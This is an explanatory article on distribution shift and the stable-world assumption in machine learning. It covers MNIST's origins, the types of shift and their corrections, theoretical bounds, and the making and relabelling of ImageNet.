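# Distribution shift and the stable-world assumption in deep learning: why benchmark data misrepresents changing real-world categories

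## What does it mean to assume a stable world?

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it meets later. Statisticians knew about the problem long before deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, made it a practical concern for many more people. Developers usually score a network on examples from the same collection that supplied its training data. Other people then deploy it in a different year or country, on pictures or text from people who had no part in that collection. The stable-world assumption is that the patterns and categories in the training data still hold in deployment, and the score is a reliable guide to the network's later performance only if they do.

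The assumption is easiest to see with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, uses handwritten digits as an example. The input is an image of a digit, and the label is the accepted answer, such as 2 or 3. During training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the network's connections until each image tends to produce its label. The trained network then assigns a label to any image, including images quite unlike those in the training data.

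A large network can nearly memorise its training examples, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Researchers therefore usually shuffle the labelled examples, train the network on one part and test it on the rest, called the test set or held-out data. A test set that many research groups use to compare their models is called a benchmark.

### Why held-out accuracy predicts future accuracy

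Write p(x, y) for the probability that input x turns up with label y. This is the distribution of the data. Let f be the trained classifier, and let 1[f(x) ≠ y] equal 1 when its answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. On n held-out examples, the measured error is

(1/n) × Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

If every held-out example is a draw from p, and none of them influenced the training, then each term has the same expected value, and so does their average:

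E(p) = Σ p(x, y) × 1[f(x) ≠ y], summed over all x and y

That is the true error rate of f on data from p, so the held-out error is an unbiased estimate of it. If the draws are also independent, *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) gives the textbook margin of error at 95% confidence as about ±2√(ν(1 − ν)/n), where ν is the measured error rate and n is the number of test examples. An error of 1% on 10,000 test examples has a margin of ±0.2 percentage points.

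Now suppose that the examples in deployment come from some other distribution q(x, y). The error that users meet is E(q), and subtraction gives

E(q) − E(p) = Σ [q(x, y) − p(x, y)] × 1[f(x) ≠ y]

This difference does not depend on the number of test examples, so a test set of ten million images would estimate E(p) to several decimal places without changing the difference. It is zero for every classifier if q equals p. Otherwise, it may still be zero for a particular classifier because new mistakes happen to offset old ones, but test data alone cannot establish that. Under the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption, the difference is zero because all examples, past and future, are assumed to be independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

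Randomly splitting a collection into training and test sets satisfies the stable-world assumption only within that collection. Shuffling puts examples from every year and source into both sets, so the sets match however much the world changed while the data was being collected. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) object to this practice for large language models because these models learn from past text but are used on future text, and shuffling across dates removes information that would help predict their later scores.

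### How MNIST came to satisfy the assumption

MNIST, a set of handwritten digits and probably the most familiar benchmark in machine learning, exists because an earlier arrangement of the same data broke the i.i.d. assumption.

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find out whether machines could read handwritten census forms. Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues (1992) describe the resulting competition in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference*. NIST sent entrants digits written by 2,100 Census field workers, which they could use for training, and later a test disc of digits written by 500 high-school students. Twenty-six organisations returned results from more than 45 systems. According to LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, many competitors had error rates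 below 1% on held-out digits from the training data, and were distressed to do much worse on the test. Only about half of the systems had test error rates below 5%. A person who classified the first 10,000 test digits, at about two a second, got 1.57% wrong.

Grother (1993), in *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases*, measured the gap with a single form of nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each new digit with stored examples and gives the closest ones the most weight. He trained it on digits from 450 writers in one group, then tested it on digits from other writers in the same group and from writers in the other group.

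| Training digits | Error on Census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

The first row gives numbers for the derivation above. A developer with only Census digits would measure an error rate of 1.7%, which would be correct for Census workers. If half of the writers in deployment were students, the same classifier's error rate would be about 4.3%, and more testing on Census digits would not reveal this. The second row shows the classifier trained on the students' handwriting, which was more varied. It did about equally well on both groups, though it made twice as many errors on Census digits as the classifier trained on them.

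One known reason the students' handwriting was harder to read is that they used the European crossed seven far more often. Kodak entered two systems that differed only in that one had crossed sevens added to its training digits, and that system's error was 4.1% rather than 4.7%. Wilkinson and colleagues also suspected motivation, since 2,100 of 3,400 field workers had chosen to return the form, while the students had to fill theirs out in class. The software may have contributed too. NIST used different programs to cut the two sets of forms into single characters, and the one for the Census forms failed on a much larger share of them. If it failed mostly on the worst handwriting, it removed many hard cases before anyone trained on the data. NIST did not work out how much each cause contributed.

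LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories responded by rearranging the data. They accepted that such a mismatch could occur in a real application, but thought it prudent, and usually possible, to guard against it. They were more bothered that their theory no longer applied. They chose the size of a classifier using structural risk minimization, which matches a model's capacity to the quantity and complexity of the training data and requires training and test data from the same distribution.

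LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain on the benchmark's web page, *The MNIST Database*, that sensible conclusions from learning experiments should not depend on which samples are used for training and which for testing. So they sorted the students' digits by writer, put the first 250 students in a new training set and the other 250 in a new test set, and added Census digits until each set held 60,000 images. No writer appears in both sets. They then scaled every digit to a standard size and centred it. The public test set has 10,000 images, half from the students and half from the Census digits.

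That is a good reason if the aim is to compare learning algorithms, but a weaker one if the aim is to predict how well a machine will read census forms. The general public fills out those forms, and Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students' attitude to the task was probably closer to the public's than the field workers' was. The original split, with field workers' writing in the training set and students' writing in the test set, arguably resembled the real job more than MNIST does.

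MNIST scores have held up very well on new digits from the same distribution. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the 50,000 test digits that LeCun's group never released and used them to check whether 25 years of experiments on the same 10,000 images had made the published scores meaningless. A small convolutional network (a kind of network designed for images) had an error rate of 0.82% on the public test digits and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, and the ranking of different models hardly changed. That difference of about a quarter of a point is small compared with the five points that Grother's classifier lost between Census workers and students. The comparison is rough because the classifiers differ, but Yadav and Bottou also concluded that a shifting distribution is "far more dangerous" than an overused test set.

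### Three statements of the stable-world assumption

The idea that deep learning in particular depends on stability owes much to Marcus, a psychologist at New York University. The eighth of his ten concerns about the method is that it "presumes a largely stable world, in ways that may be problematic". He discusses this concern in only two sentences and reports no experiment there. He expects deep learning to work best where the rules never vary, as in the board game Go, and less well in politics and economics. He also warns that stock prediction may fail as Google Flu Trends did when it estimated flu levels from web searches and missed the peak of the 2013 season. Go is a slightly awkward example, because the distribution of positions can change even when the rules don't. A new opponent, for instance, can bring about positions that never came up in training.

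The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls a similar idea the stable-world principle in his summary for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*. He argues that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer (2023) again contrasts chess and Go with ill-defined situations that can change in unexpected ways. This contrast combines stability with being well defined, but a task can be stable and still have no agreed right answer. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making*, a 2025 article on medical AI, separates the two conditions. It uses "stable-world principle" only for the requirement that an environment be predictable and not evolve unexpectedly, and treats a well-defined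 problem with a single best solution as a separate requirement.

Landgrebe and Smith (2019) make the broadest claim of the three in *Making AI Meaningful Again*. They argue that all stochastic models, which link inputs to outputs by probabilities, need a stable environment. They consider spam filtering a suitable task because people sort their own email consistently, and predicting the price of oil an unsuitable one because the price bears no consistent relation to the political and economic events that precede it. They write that even a good model soon becomes invalid, without warning to its users, if the relation between input and output changes in some minor way. This is too strong as a general rule, since Grother's classifier, trained only on Census workers' digits, still read more than 93% of the students' digits correctly. A shift usually reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends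 on the shift and the model.

### Is deep learning worse off than other methods?

The claim that all learning from data needs stability often appears alongside a separate claim, that deep learning suffers more from instability than people or simpler methods do.

It is hardly disputed that other prediction methods also depend on a stable world. The derivation applies to any f, whether it is a deep network, a regression with two variables or a clerk following a rulebook. If the world changes, the held-out score no longer justifies conclusions about how well any of them will perform. Marcus acknowledges that "all statistical techniques suffer from deviation from their assumptions", and Landgrebe and Smith list the need for stability among the limits that deep networks share with traditional regression.

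The second claim does not follow from the first. The difference E(q) − E(p) depends on where a classifier makes its mistakes, so two classifiers with the same test score can have very different error rates after the same shift. Which kind of classifier loses more accuracy has to be measured, and the evidence from digits is mixed. Grother thought neural networks were at a disadvantage because a pattern that is rare in the training data, such as the crossed seven, has little effect on a network's weights, while a nearest-neighbour method keeps every training example. Yet his own nearest-neighbour classifier made four times as many errors on the students.

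In more recent tests, neural networks did better than older methods, at least under a mild shift. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, assembled 10,000 valid US ZIP codes from NIST digits, each code in one person's handwriting, and tested classifiers trained on MNIST. A code counts as correct only if all five digits are. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) went from 2.9% errors on single digits to 10.1% on ZIP codes, a support vector machine (another pre-deep-learning method) from 2.1% to 7.0%, and a seven-layer convolutional network from 0.8% to 3.0%. Each error rate rose to about three and a half times its single-digit value, and the network's remained well below the other two.

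These numbers also show that a model can do better than expected when an assumption fails. If errors were independent and digit frequencies the same as in MNIST, the network should have got about 4.1% of the codes wrong, but it got fewer wrong than that. Wagstaff points to the different mix of digits in ZIP codes, where eights and nines are scarce. Errors concentrated among a few people with bad handwriting would also help, since they would affect fewer codes. Even on this small problem, the better method depends on where the mail is going, which the average hides. The network's error rate was 5 points higher than the support vector machine's in the area covering Colorado and Wyoming, and 11 points lower in Puerto Rico.

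Gigerenzer offers a different kind of evidence for simple rules. His main example is a rule that beat Google Flu Trends by predicting that this week's flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. The rule also assumes stability, but only from one week to the next rather than over several years. Google Flu Trends was not a deep network, so the result counts against complicated models of any type that rely on old data.

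In the digit competition, the human reader's error rate of 1.57% on the students' handwriting was better than nearly every machine's. But NIST did not report the same reader's error rate on the Census workers' handwriting, so we can't tell how much the change of writers reduced a person's accuracy.

Marcus relies on an experiment he ran in 1997, in which he trained small three-layer networks to return whatever number they received, using only even numbers in binary form. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on every odd one, answering 14 for 15, for example, whereas people extend the rule to odd numbers at once. Because every even number ends in a binary 0, the training examples fit both "copy the number" and "copy the number but put 0 in the last place" equally well. The networks behaved according to the second rule, while people already prefer the first. The experiment is good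 evidence that learners can differ outside their training distribution, but weak evidence about the far larger networks that came later.

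## In what ways can new data differ from training data?

How much accuracy a classifier loses in deployment depends on how the new distribution q(x, y) departs from the old one, p(x, y). Researchers sort these departures by splitting the distribution into two factors, which the rules of probability allow in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x|y)

In the upper line, p(x) is the frequency of each input and p(y|x) is the probability of each label for a given input. In the lower line, p(y) is the frequency of each category and p(x|y) describes what members of that category look like. Both lines describe the same data, but they lead to different guesses about what stays the same when the world changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the two lines to define three standard kinds of shift.

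In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US e-commerce company whose model predicted which customers would leave. Months later, the company found that the model did substantially worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign. The campaign had changed the mix of customers, a covariate shift that was one of two major shifts the analysts found.

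In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. More people may have pneumonia in January than in August, but a chest X-ray of a pneumonia patient looks much the same in both months.

In concept shift, p(y|x) changes because the correct label for the same input changes. Yang and colleagues give the question "Which team does Messi play for?" as an example. A model trained before 2023 may still answer Paris Saint-Germain, although the correct answer is now Inter Miami. Doctors also cause concept shift when they redefine a disease, because the same patient can then need a different label.

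New data can also contain categories that never appeared in training, so that q(y) is above zero for some y where p(y) was zero. A classifier trained on certain dog breeds may be given a photograph of another breed. If it can only choose among the breeds it was trained on, its answer will be wrong. If 3% of the new photographs show breeds that weren't in the training data, the error rate is at least 3%, however accurate the classifier is on the rest.

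These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) equals p(y) × p(x|y) / p(x), so a change in how common a category is usually changes p(y|x) too. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use coughing as an example. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but it can become much stronger evidence during an epidemic. The definition of concept shift, read literally, would also cover this case. It seems more useful to keep the term for changes in p(y|x) that the new category frequencies do not explain. When the input determines the label, as in a clear photograph of a dog, p(y|x) is 0 or 1 no matter how common dogs are. Label shift then changes p(x) but not p(y|x), so it is also a covariate shift.

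The direction of cause and effect can help in choosing which assumption to make. Lipton and colleagues, citing Schölkopf and others, associate covariate shift with predicting effects from causes, and label shift with predicting causes from effects. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is often a reasonable assumption when predicting a disease from its symptoms.

### What happens when a disease becomes rarer

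Suppose a test detects 90% of the cases of a disease and clears 95% of people without it. Doctors give it to two groups of 10,000 people. In the first group, 10% have the disease, and in the second, 1% do.

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| False alarms | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 900 of 1,350, about 67% | 90 of 585, about 15% |

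Accuracy rises slightly because the test is better at identifying healthy people than sick ones, and a larger share of patients are now healthy. But a patient who tests positive now has less than a one-in-six chance of being ill, down from two in three. Someone who tracked only accuracy would miss this. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because a program that called everyone healthy would score 99% at the lower prevalence.

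If the doctors know the new prevalence, they can correct the predictions without retraining anything. Under label shift p(x|y) is the same before and after, so applying Bayes' rule to both distributions gives

q(y|x) = p(y|x) × [q(y)/p(y)] × [p(x)/q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every label, so it is enough to multiply each old probability by q(y)/p(y) and rescale the results to add up to 1. With two labels, the arithmetic is easier in odds. The odds of having the disease before any test were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 99, which is 11 times lower. An alarm used to mean odds of 2 to 1 and now means odds of 2 to 11, or a probability of 2/13, the 15% in the table. The correction can also change decisions. If doctors act whenever a classifier gives a probability above 50%, they should now act only when the uncorrected probability is above 11/12, or about 92%.

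Often nobody knows the new prevalence, π, but under label shift the doctors can calculate it from the share of people who get an alarm, which is 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π). That share was 13.5% and is now 5.85%, so the new prevalence is 1%. Lipton and colleagues extended this calculation to any number of categories, and later learned that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. They use the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each true category, and solve one equation per category. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, as long as its answers differ enough between categories for the equations to have a single solution. Every category in the new data must also have appeared in the training data.

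The calculation is reliable only if p(x|y) has not changed. Suppose the false-alarm rate also rose from 5% to 6%, perhaps because a laboratory changed its equipment. The doctors would then see alarms for 6.84% of people and calculate a prevalence of 2.2%, more than twice the true figure.

### Reweighting the old examples

Covariate shift has its own correction, importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000. If p(y|x) has not changed, the new error rate is

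E(q) = Σ p(x, y) × [q(x)/p(x)] × 1[f(x) ≠ y]

The right-hand side is an average over the old distribution, so a developer can estimate the new error rate from old labelled examples by weighting each one by q(x)/p(x), its new frequency divided by its old one. The developer can also use these weights in training, which makes the training objective an unbiased estimate of the expected loss on the new data, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains. Under label shift, the weight is q(y)/p(y), which depends only on the label. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this case much less for continuous labels, such as prices.

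Large weights can make an estimated error rate depend on very few images. Suppose that crossed sevens, which made the students' digits harder for the census machines to read, make up one in 1,000 sevens in the old data and one in 20 in the new data. Each crossed seven then gets a weight of 50, and each plain seven a weight of about 0.95. A test set of 1,000 old sevens would contain about one crossed seven, and misreading that one image would raise the estimated error rate by five percentage points.

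*Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns of this dependence on a few examples, or even one. It adds that the usual guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, a condition that often fails in practice. The average can be infinite even when every new input was possible before. This happens, for example, when the old and new inputs both follow bell curves with the same centre, but the new curve has twice the variance. Theorists are still working on such cases. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that the developer knows them exactly.

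If the old data contained no crossed sevens, p(x) would be zero for them and the weight would be undefined. The weighted sum would leave crossed sevens out because there would be no old examples of them to count more heavily. If the classifier misread all of them, the estimate would be five points too low for sevens, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it. *Stratified Learning* (2021) therefore lists as a condition of the method that every kind of new input must be possible under the old distribution.

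Weighting can also lose its effect as a deep network trains. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained networks with weights that favoured one class over another by ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. L2 regularisation, which penalises large connection strengths, restored some of the effect, while dropout, another common technique, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan, in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), explained mathematically why the effect fades when a network can separate the classes in its training data completely. Roughly, once a network gets every training example right, there are no mistakes left to weigh against each other. This problem affects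 training with weights, but developers can still use weights to estimate the error on held-out examples.

### How bad can the error get?

Importance weighting needs p(y|x) to stay the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that requirement and looked for an upper limit on the new error instead. Their "source" is the setting that supplied the training data, and their "target" is the setting where people use the classifier. Let H be the set of all classifiers that the learning method could produce. For every classifier h in H, when there are two possible labels,

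target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The source error is what an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The divergence d compares source and target inputs. Any two classifiers in H disagree with each other on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any pair in H. Developers can estimate d without labels. Ben-David and colleagues do this by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If even a good classifier can hardly separate them, the divergence is small.

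The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H could achieve. For a spam filter, λ is small if users broadly agree about what is spam. If one user wants the newsletters that another throws away, no single filter suits both, and λ is large even if they receive identical mail.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier with the smallest combined error.

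1. Wherever h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs.
2. By the definition of d, they disagree on target inputs at most ½d more often than on source inputs.
3. On source inputs they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

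Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ.

The same steps work for ten digits, so Grother's results can show how loose the bound is. His classifier trained on students' digits had an error rate of 3.5% on Census digits and 3.8% on students' digits, so λ is at most 7.3 points for any H that includes that classifier. His classifier trained on Census digits had an error rate of 1.7% on Census digits and 6.8% on students' digits. The bound guarantees only that the latter rate is at most 9.0% plus half the divergence.

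The bound can be much looser than that. If labels are so noisy that the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time in both settings, λ is 20%, and the bound allows a 30% error rate for that classifier even if nothing has changed. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) argues that such bounds are practical only when each input has one definite label, and that the divergence is hard to compute because it requires a search for the worst pair of classifiers. Large neural networks can loosen the bound further because they are flexible enough that some pair may agree on nearly every source input and disagree on nearly every target input. Half of d is then close to 1, so the bound allows almost any error rate on the target data.

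It is still useful for showing which terms developers can measure. They can estimate the source error from old labelled data and the divergence from new unlabelled data. But λ depends on the labels of the new data, which they usually don't have, and a concept shift can raise λ without changing the other two terms.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Collecting more unlabelled data does not get around this. Suppose the old data came from the same distribution p(x, y) in two worlds, A and B, and the new inputs have the same frequencies q(x) in both. Nothing has changed in world A, but some of those inputs now have different labels in world B. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish the two worlds because it contains only the inputs.

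Any detection method that uses only old labelled examples and new unlabelled inputs receives data from the same distribution in both worlds, so its results also have the same distribution. If it raises an alarm 80% of the time in world B, it also raises one 80% of the time in world A, where there is nothing to detect. So no such method can reveal every concept shift, however many inputs it receives.

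For example, suppose a spam filter is wrong on 2% of a user's mail and correctly lets through shop newsletters, which make up 10% of it. If the user now considers the newsletters spam, the error rate rises to 12% on the same messages. Without new labels, this case looks identical to one where the user still wants the newsletters, so any estimate of the error rate must be off by at least five points, on average, in one of the two cases.

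Many real concept shifts also change the inputs. When a footballer joins a new club, for instance, news articles change too, and methods that monitor unlabelled data may detect this, though they are not guaranteed to detect every concept shift.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If nothing is assumed about the classifier, its accuracy on new data can be worked out without new labels only when the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave one possible q(y|x), the probability of each label given an input in the new data. Assuming covariate shift is enough if the new inputs were all possible before, and assuming label shift is also enough. They also showed that knowing only that the shift is one of these two types is not enough.

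In the medical test, for example, suppose the doctors see only the test results, and alarms fall from 13.5% to 5.85% of patients. If this is label shift, 1% of patients now have the disease and about 15% of alarms are right. If it is covariate shift, about 5% of patients have the disease and 67% of alarms are still right. Because the alarm rate is the same in both cases, the doctors need to examine some patients or know whether the test responds to an effect of the disease or to one of its causes.

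More recent work finds the same limit for other goals. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example with two candidate features where no amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data can determine which one a classifier should use. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of one. It points out that more unlabelled inputs describe q(x) more precisely but do not show which of the possible labellings produced the data.

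### How often does p(y|x) change in practice?

How much changes in p(y|x) matter in practice depends largely on how common they are. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured these changes in tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded facts about a person or an event. They took five datasets from the US census and traffic records, trained classifiers on data from one place or year, and tested them on data from another.

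To divide up each loss of accuracy, they used a method that compares the two settings on a shared mix of inputs, drawn from the kinds that are common in both. A difference that remains on this shared mix must come from p(y|x), and the method attributes the rest to the inputs. These are six of their comparisons, using a classifier built from many decision trees:

| Prediction | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed labels given inputs |
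|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above 50,000 dollars | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Changed address in the past year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe traffic accident | California | Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 | New York, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

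Changes in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs of settings where accuracy fell by more than eight points, and for over 60% of the loss in 70.2% of them. The same paper's introduction gives the share of pairs with mainly p(y|x) shifts as 80%, without explaining the difference. It also gives 169 as both the number of pairs with these large losses and the number of all pairs in the study, so it is unclear how many pairs the percentages describe. It is still clear enough that p(y|x) changes accounted for most of the loss in most of these pairs, but this result mostly concerns moves between places. In the comparison across years shown above, most of the loss came from changes in the inputs.

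Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main reason. Let c be some fact that the table does not record. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(y|x, c), summed over all values of c

Even if p(y|x, c) is the same everywhere, p(y|x) changes when c is more common in one place than another. In the income data, labels differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that the missing variable was how well a person speaks English. When they added it from the census survey, the loss of accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding English ability made no significant difference for classifiers moved from California to South Dakota.

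So p(y|x) can change even when a category keeps its meaning. An income above 50,000 dollars meant the same thing in both places, but the recorded facts didn't predict it equally well. The study also counts every change in p(y|x), including any caused by label shift, so its percentages don't measure how often people redefine their categories.

These results suggest that a good score on data like the training data is weak evidence of a good score elsewhere. Liu and colleagues compared 22 learning methods with 200 settings each. Accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico, whereas accuracy on the 2010 insurance data explained 75% of the variation on the 2017 data. Methods designed to cope with shifts did well in some comparisons and poorly in others. A small amount of new labelled data was more useful, and 250 examples from the group with the largest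 change in labels improved accuracy more than 250 examples from randomly chosen Puerto Ricans.

All five datasets concern economics or traffic. Liu and colleagues expect p(y|x) to change less in images and text, except when the labels are very noisy. A picture usually contains most of what someone needs to label it, as with the crossed seven, whose bar is visible. However, they did not test any images.

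## How is a benchmark like ImageNet made, and what does that leave out?

Even when a photograph shows everything needed to label it, its label in a benchmark also depends on how the builders found it and what they asked the people who checked it. ImageNet is the best example because researchers have rechecked its labels many times. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to collect tens of millions of labelled photographs for the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Nearly everyone who benchmarks on ImageNet uses a 1,000-class subset from an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this subset, which has about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so researchers usually report accuracy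 on the validation images.

### From a word to a labelled photograph

An online photograph of a whippet on a sofa can enter the benchmark only if "whippet", or something else in the picture, is on the list of classes. Russakovsky and colleagues chose 1,000 of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts. No class could be an ancestor of another in WordNet's hierarchy, so a list with "whippet" can't also have "dog". In 2010 they drew classes at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they dropped classes such as "New Zealand beach", because it is hard to say where a beach begins and ends in a picture. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the total to 120 breeds.

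The list also fixes how often each class appears. Every class has 50 validation images, so p(y) is 1/1,000 for whippets and laptops alike, and dog breeds account for 12% of the score. Few deployments are likely to have that mix, so nearly every user of an ImageNet model should expect some label shift.

Deng and colleagues then sent the synonyms for each class to several image search engines, which returned at most about a thousand results per query. To get more, they added words from the parent class ("whippet dog") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected over 10,000 candidate images per class on average. Photographs that no query retrieved were left out, and the search largely determined which countries the pictures came from.

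The photograph now has a proposed label, the class whose query returned it. If a search for "studio couch", another of the 1,000 classes, had returned the same picture, its proposed label would have been "studio couch".

Only about 10% of image search results were correct at the time, so Deng and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. For the class "whippet", for example, each worker saw a set of candidate images with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and picked the images that contained a whippet, whatever else was in them. Workers could accept or reject the proposed label but not change it, and they did not see the other classes.

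Deng and colleagues used workers' votes to decide which images to keep. For each class, they had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images, and used these votes to estimate how far to trust any combination of yeses and noes. Two yeses and no noes meant 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat", so harder classes needed more votes. They dropped images that divided the voters, which presumably often showed a half-hidden or distant animal. About a fifth of the classes in 2009 had very few images, either because the web had few or because a picture can hardly show the concept, as with "two-year-old horse". People readily accepted the remaining photographs as examples of their class, so these are probably easier to classify than the images a deployed model would receive.

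The validation images went through these steps up to three years after the training images, and the two sets do not quite match. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the "canoe" class contains mostly canoes in the training set but only kayaks in the validation set. Of the 50 validation images of planetariums, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. The i.i.d. assumption therefore fails for some classes even within the benchmark.

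Early checks suggested that the labels were very accurate. Deng and colleagues had other people verify a sample of classes and found 99.7% of the labels correct. Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors in 1,500 test images, or 0.3%, with a margin of about 0.3 points. Later audits found far more errors than chance could explain. The most likely reason is that the early checkers, much like the original workers, judged whether the proposed label looked right rather than whether one of the other 999 would be better.

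### Showing people the alternatives

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how much the form of the question affects which labels workers accept. They took ten validation images from each class, 10,000 in all, and combined each image's original label with ten models' predictions to get about 14 possible labels per image. They first repeated the original procedure, asking workers about each label on its own. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the original one. Even when an image seemed to show a single object, workers sometimes accepted as many as ten classes.

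Then a new group of workers saw the most plausible labels side by side, chose one for each object and identified the main object. These workers settled on far fewer labels. The original yes-or-no check evidently often missed the search engines' mistakes, especially among similar classes such as ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier.

More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that differed from the label. Models often matched the label anyway. In pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, workers tended to consider the military uniform the main object, while models answered "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect the models had learned that pictures with both the helmet and the uniform are usually labelled as the helmet. That would be a shortcut feature, one that predicts the label in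 the training data but fails elsewhere.

In the same year, *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReaL, a new set of labels for the whole validation set. Six models proposed labels. For about half the images, all the models agreed with the original label, and Beyer and colleagues kept it without human review, so any labelling mistake that all the models had learned to repeat would have survived. For the rest, five people judged each proposal. ReaL has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and none for the other 3,163. Measured against ReaL, the original labels were correct for 90.0% of the images and two of the best models scored about 90.5%, so these models predicted people's judgements slightly better than the original labels did. An extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on ReaL among the less accurate half of the models, but only 0.51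 among the more accurate half.

### ReImageNet

The most thorough correction so far is ReImageNet, from August 2026, which Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They trained seven annotators rather than hiring an anonymous crowd, and divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related ones, such as birds. Before labelling, annotators looked through the images of each class and wrote a working definition in a shared table. They could also change a class name that did not fit the images. For example, WordNet's definition of "ear, spike" refers to spikes of grain, but most of the images show corn.

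Annotators then drew a box around each noticeable object from any of the 1,000 classes. An object detector suggested up to five boxes, and a vision-language model (one trained on images and text) suggested 20 classes with example photographs. Annotators could ignore these suggestions, answer "not sure", or say that the image showed no listed class. To check consistency, Volkov and colleagues periodically gave several annotators the same images without telling them.

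Volkov and colleagues had expected earlier research on ImageNet's problems to let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but many of the difficult cases only came up once people were labelling. At first the annotators had to label every visible object. Some objects, like the socks of a person near a fountain, were only a few dozen pixels wide, and annotators could identify them only by zooming in and guessing from context. The labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team changed the rule to cover objects that stand out on first viewing. Annotators also asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. In response, the team added tags for depictions, reflections and objects that people can identify only by reading text.

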